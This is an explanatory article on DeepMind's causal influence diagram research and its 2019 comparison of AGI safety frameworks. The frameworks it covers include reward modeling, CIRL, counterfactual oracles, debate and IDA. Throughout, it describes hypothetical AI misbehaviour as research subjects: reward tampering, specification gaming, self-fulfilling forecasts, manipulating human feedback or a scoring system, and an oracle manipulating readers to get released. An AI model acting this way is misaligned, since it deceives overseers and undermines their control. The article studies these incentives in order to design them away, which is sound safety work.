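# The causal incentives program and its comparison of AGI safety frameworks

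## Causal influence diagrams and the problem they were meant to solve

The causal incentives program is a line of AI safety research that began in 2019 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its members represent an AI system and its environment as a causal influence diagram (CID), a graph that shows what the system decides, what its objective rewards, and what causes what in its environment. They use the diagram to try to work out what the system would have an incentive to do. One early use was to compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial agents that can outperform humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Tom Everitt of DeepMind is an author of most of the papers. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, later founded a working group with him.

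By 2018, researchers had proposed many ways to make AGI safe. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed the safety problems they had identified and surveyed recent attempts to solve them. But the field lacked a way to compare these attempts. Some researchers presented their proposals as modifications of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Others offered a new setup with its own concepts and assumptions.

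*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two methods for making an agent learn what a person wants. In reward modeling, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback computes the agent's reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an agent act in the same environment towards the same reward, but only the human knows the reward, so the agent has to infer it from the human's actions. Readers of the original papers could see that the mathematics was different, but it was much harder to see whether the difference mattered for safety or was only one of presentation.

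Research on how agents go wrong was just as scattered. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the first paper of the program, reviewed work on agents that tamper with their reward, their observations or their shutdown signal. Much of that work relied on philosophical argument, or on mathematical models that were each built to study one kind of tampering and whose results are hard to apply to other problems. Yet nearly all of the worries concerned what a capable optimiser stands to gain.

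### What "incentive" means

In this literature, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would help it achieve the objective it optimises, regardless of what its designers want. The first CID paper uses the video game Pong as an example. An agent rewarded for winning points has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and to learn where those places are. Designers don't have to write either aim into the objective, because both follow from the objective and the rules of the game.

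Designers are happy with those two incentives, but there are others they would rather not have created. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) cites an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners for score. It learned to collect power-ups over and over and never completed the track. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but it could score more by collecting power-ups.

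To say that an agent has an incentive is to describe the best available policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions given what the agent knows. It implies nothing about desire or awareness. The analysis therefore assumes perfect rationality, which Everitt and colleagues concede in the first CID paper is almost always unrealistic. They defend the assumption on the grounds that systems approach rational behaviour as they grow more intelligent. This seems a fair reason to study incentives early, but it does not justify predictions about any particular system, because a weak agent may never discover what it stands to gain. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent's incentives often depend as much on its beliefs as on the actual state of the world.

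### A one-step example

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a later overview by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explains the notation with a one-step Markov decision process. This is the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, reduced to a single step in which an agent finds the world in some state, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the resulting state.

```
(S1) ----------> (S2) -----> <R2>
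  :                ^
  :                |
  '....> [A1] -----'

(  ) chance node     [  ] decision node     <  > utility node
---> causal link     ...> information link
```

For example, suppose the agent is an automatic sprinkler. S1 is the state of the ground in the morning, dry or wet. A1 is the sprinkler's action, to water or not. S2 is the state of the grass that evening, healthy or not, and R2 is a reward of 1 for healthy grass and 0 otherwise.

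S1 and S2 are chance nodes, which represent variables whose values the agent does not pick directly. A1 is a decision node, usually drawn as a square. R2 is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, and represents the quantity that the modeller assumes the agent maximises. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. The solid arrows are causal. The ground and the watering both affect the grass, and the grass determines the reward.

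The dotted arrow from S1 to A1 is an information link, which means the sprinkler can observe whether the ground is dry when it decides. Its policy determines how it uses that information, and the same diagram would fit a sprinkler that waters every morning regardless. If a chance node has no arrow into the decision, the agent cannot observe it before deciding, however important it is.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from A1 to S1, because watering cannot change the earlier state of the ground. No arrow runs directly from A1 to R2 either, so the sprinkler can earn reward only through its effect on the grass. A designer who suspects that the system could alter the reward counter directly has to draw a different diagram, with a path from the action to the counter. An information link from S2 back to A1 is impossible because it would create a loop, which the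 graph must not contain.

None of this involves quantities, so the same diagram fits a lawn that nearly always responds to watering and one that hardly ever does. This is useful early in a design, when people often know roughly what affects what but could not assign probabilities. But the structure alone does not help compare the strength of two incentives, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*.

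### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the ground is dry on half of all mornings. The right treatment is to water dry ground and leave wet ground unwatered. Grass is healthy 90% of the time after the right treatment and 10% of the time after the wrong one. The best policy waters only when the ground is dry and earns 0.9 on average. Without the information link, the sprinkler could not tell dry mornings from wet ones, and no policy would earn more than 0.5 on average.

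Now suppose the sprinkler waters every day. Someone who sees healthy grass in the evening can infer that the morning was probably dry, with probability 0.9. But if a gardener had torn up the lawn that afternoon and laid healthy turf, the healthy grass would be no evidence about the morning, and the probability that the ground was dry would stay at 0.5. Laying the turf is an intervention. It sets a variable, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causality the program uses, writes this intervention as do(S2 = healthy).

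An ordinary influence diagram does not support interventions like this one. The modeller can use it to compute what follows from adopting a policy, so the link from a decision to its consequences is causal, but the arrows between other variables need not be. Suppose S1 were the reading on an accurate moisture gauge instead of the moisture itself. The same four nodes with the same probabilities would still make a correct influence diagram, and a planner would get the same best policy from it. Wetting the ground would affect the grass and pushing the gauge's needle to "wet" would not, but the ordinary diagram cannot distinguish the two cases.

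In a CID, every arrow other than an information link must be causal, so the gauge would need a separate diagram with an extra node for soil moisture, which affects both the reading and the grass. Causation matters for incentives because what an agent can gain by changing something depends on what the change would cause. In their overview, Everitt and colleagues claim that it is often impossible to infer incentives from less information than a CID contains.

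A counterfactual is more demanding, because it concerns one particular occasion. This morning the ground was dry, the sprinkler watered it, and the grass is healthy. Would the grass have been healthy if the ground had been wet and the sprinkler had run all the same? The figures of 90% and 10% do not settle the matter. Here are two gardens that both fit them:

- In the contrary garden, the grass responds normally on 90% of days. On the other 10% it responds the wrong way round, and does well only under the wrong treatment.
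- In the stubborn garden, the grass responds normally on 80% of days. On 10% it is healthy whatever anyone does, and on 10% it is unhealthy whatever anyone does.

No experiment on the ground, the sprinkler or the grass could distinguish these gardens. But in the contrary garden, the right treatment worked, so today must have been a normal day and the wrong treatment would certainly have failed. In the stubborn garden, there is a one in nine chance (0.1 divided by 0.9) that the grass would have been healthy today anyway. Carey makes the same point in his thesis with two sprinkler models that differ only in their counterfactuals.

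To get an answer, the modeller has to specify the mechanism. In a structural causal influence model (SCIM), each non-decision node has a function and a random noise term. The function for the grass might be S2 = f(S1, A1, E), where E is the kind of day it is. To compute a counterfactual, the modeller uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise terms, sets the variable in question to its hypothetical value, and recomputes everything downstream.

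Everitt and colleagues define a SCIM in *Agent Incentives* as a CID together with a set of noise variables, a set of functions and a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent of each other. Decision nodes have no function until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as their function. The result is one of Pearl's structural causal models, so his definitions of intervention and counterfactual apply unchanged.

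An influence diagram and its probabilities are enough to work out the results of a policy. A causal influence diagram (CID) also lets one work out the results of intervening on any node, and a structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds counterfactuals. The program needs SCIMs because some of its incentive concepts depend on whether an agent would have decided differently had some variable been different.

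The statistician Philip Dawid had objected to this sort of modelling in 2002. According to the first CID paper, he argued that deterministic functions force modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that this arbitrary choice can change the answer, as it does with the two gardens. Carey also accepts that counterfactuals combining two incompatible versions of events generally rest on assumptions that no experiment could test. When the program's members rule out an incentive from a diagram alone, the objection doesn't affect their conclusion, because it holds for every choice of functions that fits the diagram, whichever garden is the real one. The objection does apply to claims that a particular system has a counterfactual incentive.

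### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how to make better choices under uncertainty, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the standard account in 1984. An analyst would diagram a client's problem to find the best decision, or to judge what a further piece of information would be worth before making it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say they invert this approach. They assume that a machine learning system will find good decisions by itself, and use the diagram to predict those decisions.

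Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several agents in 2003, giving each player in a game its own decision and utility nodes. This proved useful for safety proposals involving more than one system, or a system and a human.

The causal reading of the arrows comes from Pearl. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter had complained in 1995 that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear, for instance an intervention on someone's sex. They preferred to add an explicit decision node for each possible intervention, and required only that whatever a decision affects be downstream of it. The DeepMind researchers chose Pearl's stronger requirement, which let them ask about control of any node in a diagram without adding a decision for it. They credit the SCIM to Dawid, who described something very close to it in the same 2002 paper under the name "functional influence diagram".

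Everitt came to causal influence diagrams from work on reinforcement learners that corrupt their own reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drew several training setups as causal graphs and sorted the sources of misalignment in each. In one graph, the agent's policy at the next step depends on its own action and on the state of the world, so the agent can end up altering itself. They thank Pedro Ortega, later a co-author of the first CID paper, for his help with the graphs, and credit Toby Ord with the initial idea of organising the types of "wireheading", the short-circuiting of a reward signal. Everitt's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), is part of the same work. The library record gives 2019, but Everitt dates the thesis to May 2018 in his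 later papers.

These graphs had no decision or utility nodes. They showed what influenced what, but not what the agent was choosing or trying to achieve, so Everitt needed formal theorems alongside them to say anything about incentives. In the first CID paper, from February 2019, Everitt and colleagues present decision and utility nodes as the remedy, because these nodes let a reader identify possible incentives from the graph itself.

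Carey remembers discussing Pearl's work on causality with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They suspected that it could be useful for AI safety. Everitt had been drawing causal graphs since at least 2018, so the conversations probably did more to start a collaboration than to supply the idea.

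## The 2019 comparison of safety frameworks

Later in 2019, Everitt and colleagues used the notation to represent the main proposals for safe AGI, including reward modeling and CIRL. They define a framework as a way of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment so that it learns or achieves some goal. A safety framework is one that highlights or addresses a problem in AGI safety. They left out details such as the choice of training algorithm because these can obscure behaviour patterns that all capable systems in a framework would share.

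The paper contains thirteen diagrams, some showing frameworks that build on reinforcement learning and the rest showing systems that answer questions. It does not rank the frameworks, report experiments or prove theorems. It claims that a shared notation makes the assumptions behind each framework, and the differences between them, easier to see.

### Frameworks built on reinforcement learning

The simplest diagram extends the sprinkler's Markov decision process (MDP) over several steps. Each action has an information link only from the current state, because earlier states add no information about the future once the agent knows the current one.

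This diagram assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. If it doesn't, the diagram needs two more nodes, one for the unknown facts about how actions change the state and one for the unknown facts about which states earn reward. The agent also needs information links from past states and rewards, which are its evidence about those facts. For agents that see only part of the state, another variant replaces the links from states with links from observations.

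All these diagrams treat the reward function as a fixed rule. In practice, a physical system computes the reward, and the agent may be able to alter that system. To represent this, Everitt and colleagues give the reward function its own node at every step. In the resulting diagrams, the agent can earn more reward by influencing the reward function instead of doing the task.

Current-RF (reward function) optimization is a proposed way to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function. The agent predicts which states each policy would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. In the diagram, rewards at later steps depend on the current function, so the agent gains nothing by changing it for later use.

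A designer may be unable to write down a good reward function. Reward modeling and CIRL are attempts to have the agent learn one from a person.

### Reward modeling and CIRL

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed reward modeling for tasks that users understand only implicitly. The user's feedback can be demonstrations, numerical rewards or preferences between behaviours. Everitt and Shane Legg, two of the four people who wrote the comparison, also co-wrote this paper, so they had helped propose one of the frameworks they compared.

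Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a two-player game in which the robot initially knows only how probable each possible reward function is.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with cooking. The human wants a particular recipe, the robot doesn't know which one, and both earn a reward of 1 if they succeed in preparing it. The same kitchen can serve to compare the two frameworks. Here are simplified versions of their diagrams, reduced to the parts that differ:

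```
Reward modeling

(preferences) ----> (feedback) ----> <later reward> <---- (later state)
                        ^                                       ^
                        |                                       |
                        '---------- [robot's action] -----------'

CIRL

(preferences) ---------------------> <later reward> <---- (later state)
      :                                                     ^       ^
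      :                                                     |       |
      '....> [human's action] ------------------------------'       |
                    :                                               |
                    '....> [robot's next action] -------------------'
```

In reward modeling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. Everitt and colleagues write the reward at step i as

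R_i = M(S_i | D_1, ..., D_{i-1})

where M is the reward model, S_i is the current state and the D terms are the feedback so far. The feedback comes from

D_i = G(S_1, A_1, ..., S_i, A_i; Θ^H)

where G is the process that generates feedback, the A terms are the agent's actions and Θ^H stands for the human's preferences. If the person has rated soup highly every evening, the model will give soup a high reward. If the person rates dishes carelessly, the rewards will be wrong even though the preferences have stayed the same.

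In CIRL, an arrow runs directly from preferences to reward. If the person wants soup, soup gets a reward of 1 and other dishes get 0, regardless of how anyone rates them.

The agent's information also differs, because a robot under reward modeling receives the rewards that the model computes, while a CIRL robot never sees a reward. The CIRL robot has to rely on watching the human. If the human takes out a stockpot, for example, that is evidence that they want soup. The robot may still be uncertain at the end of the evening whether it made the right dish.

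In CIRL, the human's actions inform the robot and also help determine the next state. A person who takes out a stockpot shows the robot what to cook and gets some of the cooking done. In reward modeling, the human's feedback affects the rewards instead. "Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" notes that the two frameworks are otherwise closely related, if the human's actions in CIRL are treated as a form of feedback.

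The comparison identifies the indirect path from preferences to reward as a key difference, but does not discuss what an agent could do with it. The equations imply that the robot can affect its own reward by affecting the feedback, because feedback depends on the robot's earlier behaviour and later rewards depend on feedback. Suppose the person prefers soup, but the robot makes a salad and talks the person into rating it highly. The next salad will then earn more under reward modeling, but not under CIRL, because there the robot cannot change the preferences that determine the reward.

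This makes CIRL look safer, but part of the advantage comes from an unrealistic assumption in its diagram. No device can read a person's preferences and supply the correct reward, so a real CIRL robot would have to act on an estimate based on assumptions about how people with given preferences behave. If those assumptions were wrong, the robot might confidently cook the wrong dish, and the diagram would not show the error. The reward modeling diagram at least has a node for the data that could mislead the agent.

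### Frameworks that answer questions

A question-answering system takes a query and returns an answer. An image classifier is one example, with the image as the question and the label as the answer. A more powerful question-answering system might help a doctor make a diagnosis or a politician choose a climate policy. Everitt and colleagues see some safety advantages in such systems, because they do not affect the world directly and do not plan for the long term.

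In supervised learning, developers train a system on questions whose correct answers they obtain independently. In the diagram, the reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world, here the correct label. No arrow runs from the answer to the state, because the system's output does not affect the label. Automated proof checking has the same structure, since the system cannot influence whether a given proof is valid.

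Adding an arrow from the answer to the state gives the diagram for self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose developers score an online stock forecaster after traders have acted on its forecasts. If traders trust the forecaster, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless next week could bankrupt the company. The forecast would then be correct and earn full reward. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists this effect of advice on outcomes among the fundamental issues with AI oracles, systems that people use only to answer questions.

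Stuart Armstrong's proposed solution is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded according to what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. The diagram has two copies of the world state, one for the actual world and one for the world where the answer goes unread. The answer can influence only the first copy, and the reward depends only on the second. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced this kind of paired diagram, called a twin network, in 1994.

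All these designs require someone to find out eventually whether the answer was right. This is impractical for a question such as which climate policy will give the earth a healthy climate in 100 years. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems recommend different answers and argue over them. The user decides which system was more convincing, and that system gets the reward. The diagram shows the two systems as separate agents whose rewards depend on the user's judgment. Debate avoids the wait for the outcome but doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

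Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the same year, splits a hard question into easier ones. Weaker systems answer the easier questions, the user combines their answers into an estimate, and developers train a stronger system using the estimate in place of the correct answer. The stronger system can then help train an even stronger one. The diagram shows one round, in which the new system does well by matching the estimate.

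Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) uses a large collection of services instead of a single general agent. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal. One might supply a model of the world and another make plans. Drexler argues that the main safety concern is what the services do together. In the diagram, every service has its own decision and utility nodes, and one service's output can be another's input.

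### A forecast of bankruptcy under three designs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the arrow from the answer to the state matters. Suppose a firm has a 0.10 chance of failing this week. If people read a forecast that it will fail, the chance rises to 0.95, but a forecast of survival doesn't change it. The system must predict failure or survival, and it scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, as Everitt and colleagues score oracles in the first CID paper.

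| Design | Expected reward for forecasting failure | Expected reward for forecasting survival | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on independent outcomes | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | Survival |
| Scoring after people read the forecast | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | Failure |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | Survival |

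When developers score the forecast after people read it, the system scores best by predicting failure, even though the firm would probably have survived otherwise. This makes its forecasts correct 95% of the time instead of 90%, so anyone who judged it by accuracy would prefer it to an oracle that did not influence the firm.

Supervised learning and the counterfactual oracle give the same figures here, but they would not stay equivalent in use. The supervised system learned from firms whose fates its forecasts could not affect. Retraining it on firms whose investors had read its forecasts would bring back the bad incentive, but without retraining, its knowledge of the market would go out of date. A counterfactual oracle can keep learning from new cases because its developers conceal some of its new answers until they know the outcome. A participant in the forum thread *problems with counterfactual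 oracles* argues that this is the point of the design. As long as the oracle cannot predict which cases will count for training, it cannot treat them differently from the rest.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out the procedure. On a small, random share of questions, nobody sees the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. On all other questions, the oracle receives zero reward and the operators shut it down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

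R = I_E S(F, o)

where F is the quantity the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden (event E) and 0 otherwise. They use a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score for reporting the expected value of F. A simple example is −(F − o)², which penalises the squared error.

The oracle can earn reward only when E occurs, so its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot influence this value. In the bankruptcy example, if the operators conceal one answer in a hundred, the expected reward for forecasting survival is only 0.008, but that is still higher than the −0.008 for forecasting failure.

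In the first CID paper, Everitt and colleagues represented this procedure with two diagrams. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead into the reward. When the answer stays hidden, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. The twin network in the later paper puts the same idea in one diagram, but it shows only the objective and omits the coin toss that makes it possible to train an oracle this way.

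A drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that its published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 when nobody saw the forecast, the oracle learns to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts went to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

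By the same formula, a public forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. A system scored on public forecasts would have an incentive to give that answer. So someone who wants to know how the company will do once the forecast is public can't get the answer from a counterfactual oracle without further work.

The procedure also restricts what people can ask. An oracle can give useful advice on whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle might predict that people will read the second one's answer, and would then forecast a world in which a forecast is public.

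Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes. This follows from the diagram, but the diagram includes no way for the oracle to influence the automated system that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the scoring system must not be vulnerable to manipulation. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* objects that this only moves the difficulty, because developers who doubt that people can resist a superintelligent system's manipulation must now build a machine that can, and they can't check the concealed answers for signs of trouble.

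Other participants in the thread point out that the oracle must care only about its current question. If it also wanted future copies of itself to succeed, it might manipulate its readers into releasing it even when its current answer could earn no reward. The design may still be an improvement, since it removes a known reason to manipulate readers. But its safety depends on how securely the developers can build the scoring system and on what the trained oracle cares about, and the twin network includes neither.

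### What the diagrams leave out

Everitt and colleagues discuss several limitations of their comparison. Every diagram assumes that agents maximise their utilities, but developers often freeze a system after training. The system then receives no reward, so its utility is what they call "a kind of fiction". They defend the assumption by taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it is reasonable to treat a system as an agent with goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to those goals. They also assume that the agent knows which framework it is in, either by design or from earlier training.

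This approach misses failures that come from a system's weaknesses. The paper mentions bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well a system can reason, and adversarial inputs, which exploit flaws in an imperfect system. Neither shows up prominently in an analysis of what a rational agent would want. It is also difficult to represent an agent that damages or modifies itself until it no longer pursues clear goals. CAIS fits the notation awkwardly too, because each service can be drawn as an agent but the collection does not behave like one.

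The diagrams also reflect the modeller's choices. An accurate diagram should follow certain rules, such as having a directed path from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y. But several diagrams of the same framework can satisfy these rules, because the modeller can combine or split variables.

In the basic MDP diagram, one can count the device that computes the reward as part of the state. Drawing it as a separate node produces the diagram for a modifiable reward function. Both diagrams could describe the same robot, but only the second shows a path through the reward function, which is a sign of possible tampering. If a diagram has no such path, the problem may be absent or hidden inside one of the nodes.

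Modellers can also leave variables out. The reward modeling diagram omits the reward model because an arrow from feedback to reward is enough. It must include the human's preferences, because they are the common cause that makes one piece of feedback informative about another.

A more consequential omission is recursive training. Reward modeling and IDA are both supposed to scale to tasks that people cannot judge unaided, by using earlier AI systems to help train later ones. The paper reports that drawing the earlier systems as agents made the diagrams complicated without adding much insight. The reward modeling diagram instead includes them in the process that generates feedback. This keeps the diagram readable but leaves out the important risk that an earlier system with its own goals might gain by giving misleading feedback. The diagram has no utility node to represent those goals.

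The comparison also has no diagram for indifference methods, which aim to make an agent neutral about events such as its own shutdown. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) counts these methods among the most promising frameworks.

### The forum discussion

The authors shared the paper on an online forum for AI alignment researchers and asked whether the diagrams were accurate and helpful. Several readers liked the idea. One thought it could address failures in which a system optimises a measure that no longer reflects what its designers care about.

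Another reader did not find such diagrams especially useful. He argued that each box stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes are usually far more informative about a system than the connections between them. If people need the text to understand the diagram, he suggested, perhaps they should just use the text. Everitt replied that the authors did not regard CIDs as the only diagrams worth using. He said he had also looked at information flow diagrams but found them surprisingly hard to make precise, whereas CIDs have a formal meaning.

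That reply explains why one might choose CIDs over other diagrams, but it doesn't address the worry about the boxes. The worry is more serious for some comparisons than for others. A single arrow accounts for the bad incentive of a forecaster whose answers move the market, but CIRL depends heavily on what the robot assumes about human behaviour, which the arrows barely show.

The same reader complained that the diagrams for CIRL and IDA divide up the algorithms too differently to be meaningfully compared. Everitt answered that the frameworks are specified at different levels. In CIRL, roughly, the agent somehow infers preferences from human actions, while IDA comes with a reasonably detailed training objective. He added that drawing the diagrams helps people notice this difference. It's a fair defence, but it limits what the paper can deliver, because a shared notation can reveal that two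 proposals are not directly comparable without making them comparable.

A third reader disputed the claim that counterfactual oracles fix the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. He asked why anyone should expect the automated scoring system to resist manipulation or measure the right quantity. The authors agreed that their argument is valid only under those assumptions.

He also challenged their claim that a deployed agent acts as if it were optimising its training reward. He said the objective that best explains a trained agent's behaviour often differs from the one its developers trained it on. The authors called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

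This objection affects every framework in the paper that involves training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains how the gap can arise even in supervised learning, where several policies can fit the same historical data equally well. In the example of the firm that might go bankrupt, one system might learn to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and another might learn to predict what will actually happen. In training, both give the same answers and earn the same reward, because nobody read forecasts about those past firms. The supervised learning diagram is also the same for both, even though after deployment the first system would predict survival, while the second could predict failure and bring it about.

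## How incentives are read off a diagram

In the 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues pointed to incentives in their diagrams but proved nothing about them. The rules for finding incentives from the arrows come from three other papers, published between 2019 and 2021. The concepts and their names changed over that period.

### From two concepts to four

In the first CID paper, from February 2019, Everitt and colleagues define two incentives for agents that make a single decision. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if it could get more utility by observing the variable before deciding. It has an intervention incentive if it could get more by controlling the variable. Decision analysts had long used both ideas under the names "value of information" and "value of control".

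*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that these definitions overstate an agent's incentives. A chess program always has an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, even though no move would bring it about. A pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The paper therefore added two narrower concepts. A control incentive concerns a variable that the agent can influence through its decision, and a response incentive concerns a variable that its decision has to depend on.

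Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated this in the first paper, where they remark that we may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. They still saw a use for the broader concept, because a diagram only approximates reality and an agent may find an influence that its designers left out. For example, a Super Mario player can make the game run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. An intervention incentive for a variable that the agent can't influence in the diagram therefore shows what could go wrong if the diagram is incomplete.

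*Agent Incentives* (2021) combined the two earlier papers and kept all four concepts. Observation and intervention incentives went back to their older names, value of information and value of control. Control incentives became instrumental control incentives. In their later overview, Everitt and colleagues explain that the new name stresses control as a means to an end rather than a side effect.

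All four definitions assume a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process.

### Value of information

Let V*(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in a model M. A variable X has value of information if

V*(M with the link X → D) > V*(M without the link X → D)

where D is the decision. In the earlier sprinkler example, the best policy earned 0.9 when the sprinkler could observe the ground and 0.5 when it couldn't, so observing the ground is worth 0.4. The definition doesn't apply to variables downstream of the decision, since they cannot have information links into it.

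This calculation needs probabilities, but a graphical criterion needs only the arrows. The first CID paper illustrates it with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker:

```
(firmware) ---> (step count) ---> (distance estimate)
                  ^      :                :
                  |      '..>[calories]<..'
                  |               |
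                  |               v
             (activity) ----> <fitness>
```

The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The system cannot observe the person's physical activity directly.

The criterion relies on d-separation, a test for whether one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. It looks at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether anything blocks the path:

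- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B, or something downstream of B, is known.

If every path is blocked, the variables are d-separated, and learning one gives no further information about the other. The least intuitive case is a collider, such as a step count that depends on both a person's activity and the tracker's firmware. The activity and the firmware are unrelated, but once the system observes a high count, learning that the firmware overcounts steps is evidence that the person was less active than the count suggests.

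A diagram permits value of information for X exactly when X is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The step count meets this condition because it is evidence of activity, which affects fitness. The firmware also meets it, as does activity, although the system can't observe activity. The distance estimate fails because it adds no information about activity beyond the step count.

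### Response incentives

An optimal agent can ignore any observation that fails this test. Everitt and colleagues delete the information links from all such observations and call the resulting graph the minimal reduction. In the fitness example, this removes the link from the distance estimate to the calorie recommendation.

A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision. In symbols, there is a value x and a setting ε of the noise terms for which

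D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D_x is the decision after the intervention do(X = x). The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and cannot revise it afterwards. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The word "every" matters because, when two actions are equally good, an optimal policy might choose between them according to something irrelevant.

The graphical criterion is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. *Agent Incentives* applies it to an imagined university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Gender does not affect an applicant's school, education or grades.

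The predictor observes gender but can ignore it, so the minimal reduction has no link from gender to the prediction, and gender has no response incentive. But race has a path to the prediction through high school, which the predictor needs, so a response incentive on race is possible. That possibility disappears if the university stops giving the predictor the applicant's high school.

This example also shows how response incentives differ from value of information. When the predictor can use an applicant's high school, also knowing the applicant's race would not improve the prediction, but the best prediction still depends on race indirectly. If high school is unavailable, the prediction no longer depends on race, but knowing race would improve it. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exactly when every optimal policy violates counterfactual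 fairness, the standard that changing the attribute should not change the decision. In safety, a response incentive can be desirable, for instance when the variable is a shutdown instruction.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable X has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how X is determined. Formally,

max over π and g of E[U_g] > max over π of E[U]

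where U is total utility, π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X, with the same inputs as the old one. The criterion is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction.

The path to fitness may go through the decision. Better firmware would improve fitness indirectly, by making the step count more accurate and so allowing better recommendations. The distance estimate has no value of control, because its only path to fitness begins with the information link that the minimal reduction deletes.

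An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence X. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, in which one hypothetical supplies the input to another. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy and observes o. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had made some other decision d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision affected everything else as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for all optimal policies,

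E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

A 2023 post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues for the working group explains instrumental control incentives by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, X has an instrumental control incentive. The criterion on the diagram is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

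The inequality sign requires only that the two values differ, so the concept is broader than its name suggests. Suppose a medical system prescribes a drug that cures a patient, which adds 2 to its utility, but causes nausea, which subtracts 1. Prescribing the drug gives a utility of 1, but would give 2 if nausea stayed at its level without the drug. These values differ, so nausea has an instrumental control incentive, even though the system would do better if the drug didn't cause it.

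Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intent gives a different result in this case. Under their definition, a system intends to affect X if some worse policy would do as well as the chosen one if the effect on X were guaranteed anyway. Withholding the drug would be even worse if the patient were going to feel sick regardless, so the system does not intend the nausea. Carey shows that intent and instrumental control incentives nevertheless have the same graphical criterion, so a reader cannot tell from the arrows alone whether an effect is wanted.

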